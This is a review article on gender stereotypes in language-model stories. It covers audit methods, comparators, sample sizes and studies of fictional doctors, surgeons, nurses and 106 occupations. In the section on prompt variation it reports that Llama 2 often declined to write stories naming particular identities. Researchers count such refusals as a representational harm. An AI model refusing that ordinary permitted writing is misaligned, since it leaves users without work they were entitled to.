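# Stereotypes in Stories Written by Language Models: Evidence on Professions, Health and Readers

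## How researchers look for stereotypes in machine-written stories

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. People use them to write bedtime stories, classroom texts, teaching cases for medical students and most other kinds of fiction. Since about 2021, researchers have examined who appears in these stories, what roles they have and how they are described. They usually do this through an audit, in which they send a model many planned prompts (the requests a user types) and measure patterns in the responses.

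A typical prompt, "Write a story about a surgeon", specifies only an occupation. The model has to supply a name and, in English, almost certainly a pronoun. It will probably also add an age, a patient, a nurse, someone who panics and someone who stays calm. A reader learns very little about the model from one story in which the surgeon is a man called James, because plenty of surgeons are men, but a male surgeon in 380 out of 400 stories would be a pattern to explain.

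Individual stories vary even when the prompt stays the same. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a sentence about a character named Douloti from a book by Mahasweta Devi. The model continued with "he" in one story and "she" in another, so either story alone would have misled anyone judging GPT-3 by it.

A stereotype is a generalised belief linking a social group to a trait, role or condition, such as the belief that women are caring or that surgeons are men. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, use a narrower definition, under which the association must also help maintain an existing social hierarchy. A compliment that does this can therefore be a stereotype. Representational harm comes from how a text depicts a group or leaves it out, rather than from denying someone a job, a loan or a treatment.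 Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don’t Talk About That*, count stereotyping, erasure and a model's refusal to write about certain identities as representational harms. Whether a skewed story changes what its readers believe has to be tested separately, because counting characters cannot show it.

"Bias" is the hardest of these words to define. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 review of the field, which found that researchers used the term for many different concerns and often specified them only vaguely. The most workable definition is a systematic gap between a model's output and a stated standard. Researchers who use this definition must say what the standard is and why the output should meet it.

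### What to vary in the prompt

In the simplest design, researchers repeat a prompt that doesn't specify a character's identity and count the identities that appear in the stories. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a line in which a talking animal announces that it must go somewhere. They used seven animals and four destinations, and they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They collected 50 stories for each combination, for a total of 23,800. This kind of audit is good at finding a model's defaults but much worse at showing how a model portrays characters it rarely produces. Only 2.2% of the animals were female, which leaves about 520 stories in which to study them.

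To learn how a model depicts a particular group, researchers use controlled prompt variation. They change only the words that name the group and keep the rest of the prompt fixed, so a consistent difference between the stories can be attributed to those words. Devinney and colleagues wrote 51 templates, such as one for a story about somebody going shopping, and filled in the person with 41 descriptions, including "someone", "a Muslim woman" and "a trans Christian". Researchers can also vary traits other than gender or race, such as personality. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) compares stories whose characters share an occupation and gender but differ in personality.

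Naming an identity in the prompt makes the results harder to interpret. When Devinney and colleagues did this, Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, often declined to write at all, and only 3,239 of 6,275 English responses counted as answers. They also noticed that some identity terms seemed to draw more refusals than others, and if so, the remaining stories are a lopsided sample. Even when the model does write a story, a prompt about "a Black woman going shopping" makes race and gender look like part of the assignment, so a story that dwells on them may reflect the request as much as the model's associations.

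Researchers can also vary the person the story is for instead of the character. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 models for bedtime stories told to a daughter or to a son, keeping the storyteller and the family's country of origin fixed. They set an unusually explicit standard: when the prompt doesn't mention a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities or roles in the stories.

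### Reading gender and race from a text

Researchers usually identify a character's gender from pronouns, but it can be hard to tell which character a pronoun refers to. If a bear meets a farmer, "she" could be either. Coreference resolution programs match pronouns to characters automatically. Finkley and colleagues labelled 200 of their stories by hand to check one such program, which reached an average F1 score of 0.95 (the score combines missed cases with false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Their stories were at most three sentences long, though, and longer ones give a program more chances to make mistakes. Lucy and Bamman allowed for such mistakes by calling a character feminine or masculine only when at least 75% of the matched pronouns agreed. Lum and colleagues classified each text by whether most of its gendered pronouns were male. This method is quick, but it could misclassify a story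 about a girl if most of the sentences are about her grandfather.

Pronouns were also missing for 48.3% of the 734,560 characters that Lucy and Bamman tracked. For these characters, they looked for titles such as "Mrs". If there was no title, they consulted American birth records from 1990 to 2019 and accepted a name as masculine or feminine if at least 90% of the babies who received it were of one sex. Inferring gender from names causes errors too, because some cultures rarely gender names, American records are a poor guide to names from elsewhere, and a name's usual gender can change within a few decades. All of these methods handle nonbinary characters badly.

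An audit's main result can depend on how it treats stories that fit none of its categories. In the animal stories studied by Finkley and colleagues, 40.6% of the main characters were masculine and 2.2% feminine. The rest were called "it", occasionally "they", or just "the pig". An audit that left those out would report a masculine share of 95%, which is also correct but describes only the gendered characters.

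Race is harder to identify in stories than gender. Devinney and colleagues had difficulty finding words that signal race as precisely and as often as pronouns signal gender. Cheng and colleagues point out that writers of American texts typically leave a white person's race unmentioned but state other people's. A story that never mentions race is therefore ambiguous, and a count of stated races will tend to undercount white characters. Surnames may hint at ancestry, but counting by surname mixes race with nationality and culture.

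To measure traits rather than identities, researchers often count words from prepared lists. Muthukumarana and colleagues used lists that included agency (acting, achieving, leading) and communion (warmth, care, relationships). Their program skipped negated words, so "not brave" did not count as "brave". But it counted words from the whole story, so "brave" added to the total whether it described a child or a dragon. A list can also produce very few matches. The one for careers produced only 320 in 62,711 stories.

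A worse failing of word lists is that they contain only the stereotypes their makers thought of. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imagined people of various races and genders, then searched the descriptions for words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans. GPT-3.5's white characters scored higher on the list of Black stereotypes than its Black characters did. This result was misleading because the list missed a pattern in the descriptions of Black women, which were full of strength, resilience and glowing skin. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced the list with a statistical method that finds the words that distinguish one group's descriptions from another's. This method catches more, but a person must then judge which of those words are stereotypes.

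Researchers can check word counts against the judgments of human readers. For Muthukumarana and colleagues, three reviewers read 50 daughter-and-son pairs. The reviewers agreed with one another fairly consistently, but how well their judgments matched the word counts depended on the trait. A difference in word frequency is evidence of different wording, but researchers still need to check whether readers would notice a difference in the story.

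### Biased compared with what

Whether an audit finds stories skewed depends on its comparator, the standard it measures them against. Suppose that 80% of a model's fictional surgeons are men, in a country where 80% of real surgeons are men. The stories are heavily skewed compared with an equal split between men and women, but they match labour statistics exactly. Researchers can't tell from the stories alone which comparator to use.

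The animal stories give a real case. Before Finkley and colleagues ran their models, Walsh and journalists at *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, had put nearly the same unfinished line to about 1,300 people. The people made the animal masculine in 39.9% of their stories, against the models' 40.6%. Anyone worried that models add extra male characters, compared with human writers, would find almost nothing there. Anyone who wanted male and female characters in equal numbers would find about 18 males for every female. And the human comparator itself turns unfavourable once the feminine share comes into view, since people wrote feminine animals in 13.4% of their stories and the models in 2.2%. (The respondents were readers of one outlet who chose to take part, so they are a rough stand-in for people in general.)

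The appropriate comparator depends on what the story is for. Labour statistics suit a text meant to portray today's hospitals accurately. It is much less clear that a bedtime story should reproduce the current workforce, since the children hearing it will not start work for another twenty years. For stories about illness, the natural comparator is disease statistics. For questions about whether models exaggerate, it is what people believe or write. An audit that reports "bias" without stating its comparator is hard to interpret.

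### How many stories are enough

A model that favors neither gender will still rarely produce an exactly even split, just as 400 coin tosses rarely give exactly 200 heads. If an audit has 400 usable stories, in which the surgeon's gender is clear, and half the surgeons are women, the standard error of that share is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 400, which is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 5 points either way. A result of 53% men is therefore compatible with an even split, but 60% would be very unlikely if the model favored neither gender.

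The margin of error grows quickly when researchers split the stories into smaller groups. Comparing 400 stories for daughters with 400 for sons gives a margin of about 7 points on the difference, because both shares are uncertain. Lum and colleagues generated 30 stories per occupation for most of their models. For one evenly split occupation, that gives a margin of 18 points, too wide to conclude much about carpenters, for example. Pooling their 40 occupations reduces the margin to about 3 points, so an audit can estimate a model's overall tendency well even when it reveals almost nothing about any single job.

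This arithmetic assumes that each story is an independent piece of evidence, which may not hold when prompts are repeated. Four hundred stories from one wording can be independent samples of how the model responds to that wording, but not of how it writes about surgeons in general, because a quirk of the phrasing can affect them all. If the 400 stories came from eight wordings, 50 from each, and stories from the same wording were only slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05, the standard correction from survey statistics would reduce them to the equivalent of about 116 independent stories. The margin would then rise from 5 points to 9.

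Machine-written stories can be very alike. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, and found that the great majority had the same plot with different national symbols. Lum and colleagues checked 10,800 of their own texts for such repetition by measuring how similar repeated outputs were and reading the most similar groups. They found real variety, so not every set of machine-written texts has this problem. They also used ten versions of the prompt for each task. This is a better safeguard than generating more stories from the same prompt, which makes the margin of error look smaller without reducing the error that repetition causes.

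### The first audits

Lucy and Bamman's study of GPT-3 set the pattern for much later research. They took opening sentences from 402 contemporary English-language works of fiction. Each sentence contained a main character's name and no gendered pronoun. They had GPT-3 continue each sentence five times and compared the results with the text that followed in the original books. The model wrote more masculine characters than feminine ones, as did the human authors. Its feminine characters appeared more often in passages about family, emotions and body parts, and its masculine ones in passages about politics, war, sports and crime.

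Stories about women and men might differ because their openings differ, for example if women's names appear more often in domestic sentences and men's in battle scenes. To control for this, Lucy and Bamman assembled 7,334 paired stories in which GPT-3 had followed the same opening with "she" in one story and "he" in the other. The paired stories still differed in topic and in how they described characters. Lucy and Bamman measured description by how close in meaning the words attached to a character were to lists of words about appearance and power. Feminine characters were described with more language about looks, and masculine characters with more language about strength and dominance. The gender gap in language about intellect was not statistically significant in the paired stories.

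They also tried to steer the model. When the opening showed a character doing something intellectual, such as interpreting or critiquing, the model described the character as more intellectual. Openings with powerful verbs did not produce more powerful characters. Even with those verbs, characters who were not masculine scored lower on power than masculine characters in general.

The pairing is clever but weaker than a controlled variation, because the researchers did not assign the gender. GPT-3 produced it while writing, so it may have written "he" because the story had already turned to a battlefield. Gender and content are associated either way, but it is unclear which influenced the other. GPT-3 was also an early model that only continued text. It lacked the post-training, including learning from human ratings, that shapes how current models respond.

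In March 2024, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published a study of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In part of the study, researchers asked for stories about people of different genders, sexualities and cultural backgrounds. According to TechCentral.ie, Llama 2's stories about boys and men often used words such as "treasure", "sea" and "adventurous", while its stories about women often used "garden", "gentle" and "husband". Women appeared in domestic roles four times as often as men. The open models tended to write men as engineers, teachers and doctors, and often wrote women as servants, cooks and prostitutes.

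Coverage tended to present this as a finding about AI in general, but the three models differed. The Star's *International Women’s Day* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 was the least biased of them. GPT-2 was already five years old by then. In June 2026 another UN body, UN Women, was still warning that AI reproduces old gender stereotypes, according to Carmo's *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (2026). However, the four-to-one figure comes from Llama 2 and can't be assumed to hold for 2026 models.

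### Short tests and long texts

Testing a model with short items takes less work than auditing its stories, and developers have long measured bias this way, using multiple-choice questions or half-finished sentences, for example. Both Google and Anthropic have reported better scores on one of these tests as a reduction in bias. Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2025) observe in *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* that fairness tests focus mainly on simple tasks. If short tests predicted how a model writes at length, researchers would have little need to read thousands of stories.

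Lum and colleagues tested this with one short task and three long ones, all using the same 40 occupations, 20 with mostly male workers and 20 with mostly female ones. In the short task, they gave a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probability that the next word would be male ("he", "his", "boy") with the probability that it would be female. In the long tasks, they asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do one of these jobs, a profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a paragraph for someone learning English.

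They scored every task in three ways. *Neutrality* is the average distance of each occupation from an even split between men and women. *Skew* is the overall lean towards men or women. *Stereotype* is the tendency to give each job to the gender that mostly holds it. The same stories can get very different results on the three scores. A model that made every character a woman would have the worst possible neutrality and an extreme skew, but its stereotype score would be zero because its female carpenters would cancel out its female nurses. If the model instead made every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman, it would have zero skew and the worst possible stereotype score.

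Lum and colleagues ran both the short test and the long ones on seven models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM). They ranked the models on each test and computed rank correlations between the tests. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other.

| Long task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
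|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Someone who used the short test to pick the least biased of the seven would have picked wrongly in all nine comparisons.

The study compared only seven models. A rank correlation among seven has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual test of significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate real relationship. Random picks would also miss all nine times in about a quarter of attempts, if the nine were independent. On skew, Lum and colleagues oddly counted the most female-leaning model as the least biased, however far it leaned. The study gives no good reason to trust short tests as a guide to stories, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The models are also old, and the long tasks, though closer to ordinary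 use, were still invented by researchers.

A model's results on one long task did not predict its results on another either. This comparison added GPT-4 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, for a total of nine models. The average correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and user profiles, and 0.06 between bedtime stories and English exercises. Nine models is a small sample, but on this evidence a model that does well on bedtime stories may do badly on classroom texts. Lum and colleagues advise teachers who care about the gender balance of their examples to test the model on the examples they intend to use.

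## Doctors, surgeons and nurses

In *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) tried the surgeon prompt on a large scale. Between December 2023 and January 2024, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Google's Gemini-pro and Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat for stories about surgeons, medical doctors and nurses. The researchers worried that such stories could influence who sees these jobs as suitable careers, but they did not test that effect.

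### Six thousand short stories

The researchers wrote ten openings, such as "Write a 100-word story about a nurse", and ten endings. One ending was blank, and the other nine specified how the story should start, for example with "The morning" or "Preparing for the day ahead". Combining the openings and endings gave 100 prompts per profession. They gave each prompt to each model five times, for 500 attempts per profession and model, and 6,000 in all.

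They chose 500 so that, even with 100 unusable stories, the remaining 400 would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. The variety of wordings also helps. With the correlation of 0.05 from the earlier example, 500 stories in groups of five would be worth about 417 independent ones. That is a slight overestimate, because the openings are near-synonyms and most of the endings suggest an ordinary working day. Stories about other events, such as a botched operation, might have a different mix of characters.

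Menz and colleagues identified each character's gender by giving the stories to three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini-pro and Mixtral) and asking for the pronoun of the doctor, surgeon or nurse. When the answers conflicted or were unclear, a person read the story and decided. They also checked 1,000 randomly chosen stories by hand and found no mistakes, which suggests a true error rate below about 0.3%. The short length helped, since a 100-word story has little room for a second character. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used stories averaging almost 1,400 words and identified gender from characters' names instead, partly because some stories were in the first person.

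Only 91 of the 6,000 attempts gave no usable pronoun. Menz and colleagues dropped these, along with any character called "they", so their results cover only men and women. The table gives the percentage of characters called "she" next to the percentage of women in the US workforce in 2022.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini-pro | Llama 2 | US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 | 84 | 68 | 79 | 39 |
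| Surgeons | 36 | 80 | 64 | 59 | 18 |
| Nurses | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 88 |

All twelve model figures are higher than the real ones. The share of surgeons who were women in GPT-4's stories was more than four times the actual share. Even the small excess for nurses removes nearly all the men. A random sample of 500 American nurses would include about 60 men, while GPT-4's stories had about ten and the other models' had almost none.

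In every model's stories, surgeons were the least likely to be women and nurses the most likely, as in the workforce. The gap between doctors and surgeons is 14 points in GPT-3.5-turbo and 20 points in Llama 2, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In GPT-4 and Gemini-pro it is only 4 points, which could be chance in samples of this size. Menz and colleagues report a significant difference between the professions in every model, but the difference between nurses and the other two professions is enough to produce that result.

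Whether the stories have too many female doctors also depends on the country. According to *Seeing Is Believing?*, women make up 53% of specialty doctors in England's National Health Service. GPT-3.5-turbo's even split therefore has too many women for the United States and slightly too few for England.

*Seeing Is Believing?* tested two image generators, which drew only 14% and 21% of specialty doctors as women. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined six image models. In five of them, 92–100% of the surgeons were men, and all six drew every nurse as a woman. Text and image models thus differ sharply in the gender they give surgeons but hardly at all in the gender they give nurses. Chen and colleagues found that the extra women in text also appear well beyond medicine. Post-training may be the cause.

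Menz and colleagues found higher shares of women than earlier research did, and they suggest that newer models may be the reason. But they also cite a study in which GPT-3.5-turbo made 58% of nurses women, compared with 100% for the same model in their own study. Unless OpenAI changed the model between the two studies, the difference probably comes from the prompts.

### Adding one word

In the second phase, Menz and colleagues added a description before the profession, as in "a humble nurse". They used 36 descriptions: six for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness) and six for seniority. In each set of six, three indicated a high level and three a low level. With 100 prompts, three professions and four models, this came to 43,200 requests. About 1% of them produced a refusal or a story with no clear pronoun.

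Words like "arrogant" are useful probes because they leave the character's gender open. If a model treated temperament and gender as unrelated, adding the word would not change the share of women. For doctors and surgeons, it changed a great deal:

| Inserted word | Share of women | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Arrogant, impolite, unempathetic | Under 12% | None |
| Incompetent, procrastinative | Under 12% | 31% for GPT-4's doctors |
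| Uninquisitive, unimaginative | Under 13% | None |
| Angry | Under 25% | 43% for GPT-4's and Gemini-pro's doctors |

GPT-4 made 84% of its doctors women when the prompt gave no personality, but fewer than 12% when the prompt specified an arrogant doctor. In a hospital with 84 female and 16 male doctors, women could make up less than 12% of the arrogant doctors only if at most two women were arrogant, even if all 16 men were.

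Real personality differences can't explain this. Menz and colleagues cite research in which female doctors scored higher than male doctors on neuroticism and lower on openness, but the models wrote more women when the prompt indicated low neuroticism or high openness.

Menz and colleagues think the results reflect long-standing stereotypes, such as the belief that anger and arrogance are inappropriate in women. *Gender Segregation in Medicine* describes research in which people expected female surgeons to be warmer and male surgeons to be more skilled. The scarcity of unempathetic women matches the first expectation. But if the models followed the second, "incompetent" should have produced more female surgeons, and it produced very few.

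Every word in the table is a criticism, so a simpler but probably incomplete explanation is that the models avoid unflattering portrayals of women. But the models did write arrogant and incompetent women as nurses, who were at least 92% female whatever the personality or seniority word.

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, come closer to separating the two explanations. They collected about 148,000 short children's stories from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of DeepSeek-R1. Most prompts asked for particular personality traits, which the researchers labelled as positive, negative or neutral and by the gender people associate with them. They then measured the balance of male and female words in each story.

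On average, positive traits led to more women in the stories, even when the traits were stereotypically male. Negative traits led to more men if they were stereotypically male and more women if they were stereotypically female. So both how flattering a trait is and which gender it is stereotypically associated with seem to matter. We can't separate these two effects using the words with the largest effects in Menz and colleagues' study, because none is a fault that people typically attribute to women, such as gossiping.

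Masoudian and colleagues counted gendered words across the whole story, so their method can't show which character had the trait. Their stories also had a different default, with male words making up about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories when the prompt included no trait. The gender a model favors can evidently vary with the kind of story.

### Senior and junior doctors

The effect of seniority was less consistent. GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 wrote fewer women when the doctor or surgeon was "senior", "chief" or "experienced" than when they were "junior", "trainee" or "inexperienced". Gemini-pro did so for doctors only. GPT-4 showed no significant difference for either profession.

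Press coverage went further than this result. The headline of Galvin's *AI models like ChatGPT think all nurses are women* continued "and senior doctors are men". A lower share of women among senior doctors does not mean that most of them are men, and the result does not hold for GPT-4. It is also unclear how much of the effect is exaggeration, because Menz and colleagues compared the stories with the workforce as a whole, not with the share of women at each rank. If women make up a larger share of real trainees than of real chiefs, some difference in the stories would be accurate.

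Other evidence makes a link between rank and gender more plausible. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, a study of images of anaesthesia and intensive care staff, reports that heads of department had the highest proportion of men, up to 90%. *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women* (Reese, 2025) reports a study in which researchers specified a person's gender and ChatGPT made up the career for a résumé. The women in these résumés were younger and less experienced.

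### Why the counts mislead

Women are well represented among the doctors and surgeons in the first table. The anaesthesiologist Sarah Saxena, who was not involved in the study, told Galvin that developers might have overcorrected the gender balance, but that the tools still perpetuate gender stereotypes. A model can make most doctors women and still make nearly all the rude ones men, because rude doctors rarely appear when the prompt gives no description and so have little effect on the total.

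Even without an inserted word, female and male doctors may differ in ways that a pronoun count misses, and a 100-word text has little room to show those differences. To study descriptions directly, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations without specifying a gender. They sorted the results by gender, using pronouns and titles, and found the words that distinguished the women from the men in each occupation. For comparison, they did the same with texts whose prompts had specified a woman or a man.

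In every occupation and model that could be tested, when the model chose to write about a woman, its wording was closer to the wording it used when the prompt requested a woman than when the prompt requested a man. The equivalent was true for men. Descriptions of female and male doctors therefore differed in more than pronouns. Across occupations, words about empathy, yoga, inspiration, diversity and advocacy were associated with women, and words about sports with men. The match between unprompted and prompted gender was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o-mini also wrote about women more often.

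Some of these differences are harmless in a single biography, since many female doctors do yoga. Mickel and colleagues are concerned about the pattern across thousands of texts. If a developer increases the number of women in a model's output without changing how the model describes them, the number of stereotyped women also rises. Their method can't examine occupations in which one gender makes up less than 10% of the texts, so it could not have compared male and female nurses in the output of models like the four that Menz and colleagues tested.

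### What a fair share would be

Menz and colleagues call on developers to update their models urgently to ensure "fair and diverse representation of gender". They also say that defining the right distribution of pronouns is beyond the scope of their study. They criticize the models for matching neither an equal split nor the real workforce.

Meeting either of those two standards would mean reducing the share of women in ten of the twelve combinations of model and profession. GPT-4's surgeons, for example, were 80% women, which would have to fall to 50% for equality or 18% to match the workforce. The two exceptions both come from GPT-3.5-turbo. Its doctors were already evenly split, and its surgeons, at 36% women, would need more women to reach equality and fewer to match the workforce. A developer who acted on the call could cut the number of female surgeons by more than half and describe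 the stories as realistic. Menz and colleagues are very unlikely to have intended this, since they want a more diverse workforce.

The researchers have a reasonable excuse for not naming a number, since medical researchers have no special authority to decide which comparator a story should meet. They also mention ways around the problem, such as gender-neutral wording or letting users specify the gender. But they call for fairness without defining a target, so developers can't tell whether a change is an improvement. The argument about career aspirations doesn't establish a target either, because the study did not test how the stories affect readers.

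The personality results support a more definite demand than the totals do. Whatever the correct percentage of female surgeons is, describing surgeons as "arrogant" should not make nearly all of them men. Developers could test whether the share of women stays roughly constant as the description changes. A model could pass with 20%, 50% or 80% women, so the test would not settle what the overall share should be, but it would detect the stereotype that the overall share hides.

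### Later models

No one appears to have repeated Menz and colleagues' full test on models released in 2025 or 2026. The four models they used are now old, so the percentages should not be read as describing current models. Several later studies address some of the same questions.

The broadest study is *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), which tested 12 models from developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in March 2025. Pikuliak asked for profiles of characters with a given job, motto or trait, such as "nurturing". The models wrote a disproportionate number of women, and men appeared mostly in profiles with stereotypically male jobs or traits. This resembles the earlier pattern in doctors and surgeons. However, Pikuliak varied jobs and traits separately, so his results can't show whether an arrogant surgeon is still almost always a man.

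*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* includes a newer model, GPT-5 nano, and combines personality with jobs, including nursing. But most of its prompts specify the character's gender, so it measures how stereotyped the language is rather than which gender the model gives a character. Across its six models, manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic personalities were associated with more gender-stereotyped language. Some of that may come from the measure, because its examples of male-stereotyped language include "ambitious" and "assertive", which would suit a manipulative character of either gender.

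*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) is a closer follow-up on nurses, though it tested a model from 2024, Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku. Rios-Sialer asked the model for a brief love story about a nurse and collected 201 responses. Three other models judged the nurse's gender. The average score was 0.73 for a female nurse and 0.02 for a male one, with the remainder assigned to neither. Where the judges assigned a gender, about 98% of the nurses were women, much as in Menz and colleagues' stories.

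Rios-Sialer then tried to make the model write a male nurse by beginning the story with "At the altar, the nurse and his partner". The score for a male nurse rose to 0.87, and the score for a same-sex couple rose from zero to 0.20. With "her partner", the same-sex score was only 0.01, so the word "partner" alone can't explain the increase. In some stories the model still made the nurse a woman. In one, the uniforms on the chair belonged to Sarah, and a man named Marcus had fallen in love with her while watching her sleep between double shifts.

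## Stories about 106 occupations

Menz and colleagues found more women than men among fictional doctors and surgeons, and this surplus extends well beyond hospitals. When Chen and colleagues asked ten models for stories about people in 106 occupations, women outnumbered men in every model's output. But when they ranked the jobs from most male to most female, the order was still much like the one people give. They call this a paradox, but the two findings are compatible because the first measures the overall share of women and the second measures how the jobs compare with one another.

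### One request, 79,500 stories

Chen and colleagues used the 106 jobs that they could match between US labour statistics and a 2003 study by Kennison and Trofe, in which people rated how male or female various jobs seemed to them. For each job, they asked each model 75 times for the opening and setting of a story and the main character's full name. They started a new session each time so that one story couldn't influence the next. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, four versions of Google's Gemini, three sizes of Google's smaller Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, all from 2024 or early 2025.

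A program then guessed each character's gender from the name. It treated a name as neutral only if its estimate fell between 49% and 51%, so a name would count as female if 55% of the people who have it are women. Despite this narrow range, the program agreed with human labels in 98.77% of the 3,000 stories that Chen and colleagues checked, so its errors were too rare to have produced the main result.

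Women made up roughly 65% to 80% of the characters, depending on the model, and sometimes more. They were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that level in only 5. In every model, the median occupation had less than 20% men, compared with 47% in the labour statistics. Women therefore exceeded 80% in at least half of the 106 occupations in each model, so the count of 35 probably understates how skewed the individual models are. The count may be lower because the occupations above 80% differ between models.

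### Counting women and ranking jobs

Chen and colleagues used two measures. The *average deviation* shows whether a model writes too many or too few men overall. For each job, they subtracted the real percentage of men from the percentage in the stories, then averaged the differences over all 106 jobs. GPT-4o's average deviation is −19 percentage points.

*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of all job pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

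An invented example with five jobs shows how the measures can come apart:

| | Men in the workforce | Men in the stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 95% | 90% | −5 |
| Engineer | 85% | 55% | −30 |
| Lawyer | 60% | 20% | −40 |
| Teacher | 25% | 5% | −20 |
| Nurse | 12% | 2% | −10 |

Every job has gained women, and the average deviation is −21 points, close to GPT-4o's. Lawyers have gone from mostly men to mostly women. Yet carpenters are still the most male, nurses are still the most female, and all ten pairs of jobs are in their original order, so tau is 1. If teachers had been slightly more male than lawyers in the stories, one pair would have flipped, and tau would have dropped to 0.8.

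"More women" therefore refers to the level and "same stereotypes" to the order, but neither measure captures how far apart the jobs are. In the example, carpenters and lawyers differ by 35 points in the workforce and by 70 in the stories. The stories divide men's jobs from women's jobs much more sharply, yet tau doesn't change. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of 41 occupations, examines which distortions shift all jobs alike and which exaggerate particular ones.

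### Stereotypes or the labour market

The more striking claim is that the models' rankings are closer to people's stereotypes than to real employment. These are the results for all ten models:

| | Average deviation from labour data (points) | Tau with labour data | Tau with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −19 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −18 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
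| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −23 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −20 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −14 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −28 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −17 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Tau is higher for the human ratings than for the labour data in all ten rows, but the gap for GPT-4o is only 0.03. The 106 jobs form 5,565 pairs. About 77% of these are in the same order in GPT-4o's stories as in the labour data, and about 78% are in the same order as in the ratings, a difference of about 80 pairs. Chen and colleagues report that each tau differs significantly from zero, but they don't test whether the two taus differ from each other.

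Gemini 1.5 Pro has the largest gap, at 0.12, but also the lowest agreement with both rankings, so it would be odd to call it the model whose stories match stereotypes most closely.

The two rankings also overlap, since people believe that most carpenters are men partly because most carpenters are men. A model that had learned only the real employment figures would still agree fairly well with the ratings. The 2003 study increases the overlap by asking participants how likely a noun was to represent a woman or a man, which is close to asking them to estimate the share of women and men in each occupation. Someone could give "carpenter" a very male rating without thinking that carpentry suits men better.

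Because the ratings are old, they could understate or overstate how closely the models match current stereotypes. If stereotypes have changed since 2003, newer ratings might match the models even better. But the models learned from decades of text, so they may reflect an earlier workforce, which the old ratings would also resemble.

The job categories in the ratings and the labour statistics also match only roughly. For example, the ratings treat "writer" and "author" separately, while the labour statistics combine them. These rough matches add noise to the labour ranking, which lowers tau even for a model that tracks employment perfectly. Every model is compared with the same noisy ranking, so ten results in the same direction are much weaker evidence than ten independent studies would be. A better test would use only the jobs where beliefs and employment disagree most and check which of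 the two the stories follow.

For now, the claim is plausible for most of these models, but for GPT-4o the comparison is close to a tie. "Same stereotypes" also overstates the similarity, because the ranking reverses more than a fifth of the pairs.

### Did post-training add the women?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra women come from post-training, perhaps because developers were trying to correct an older bias towards men. As evidence, they note that men were the protagonists in 82% of the stories written by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with no post-training.

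This comparison is weak evidence. GPT-2 XL is also far smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different, older text. It only continues the text it receives, so a polite request for a story gives it a different task than it gives GPT-4o. Any of these differences could change the characters.

Comparing versions of one model before and after post-training would be better. Most companies don't publish the intermediate versions, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its open OLMo models, along with the training data. Two research groups have used the OLMo releases.

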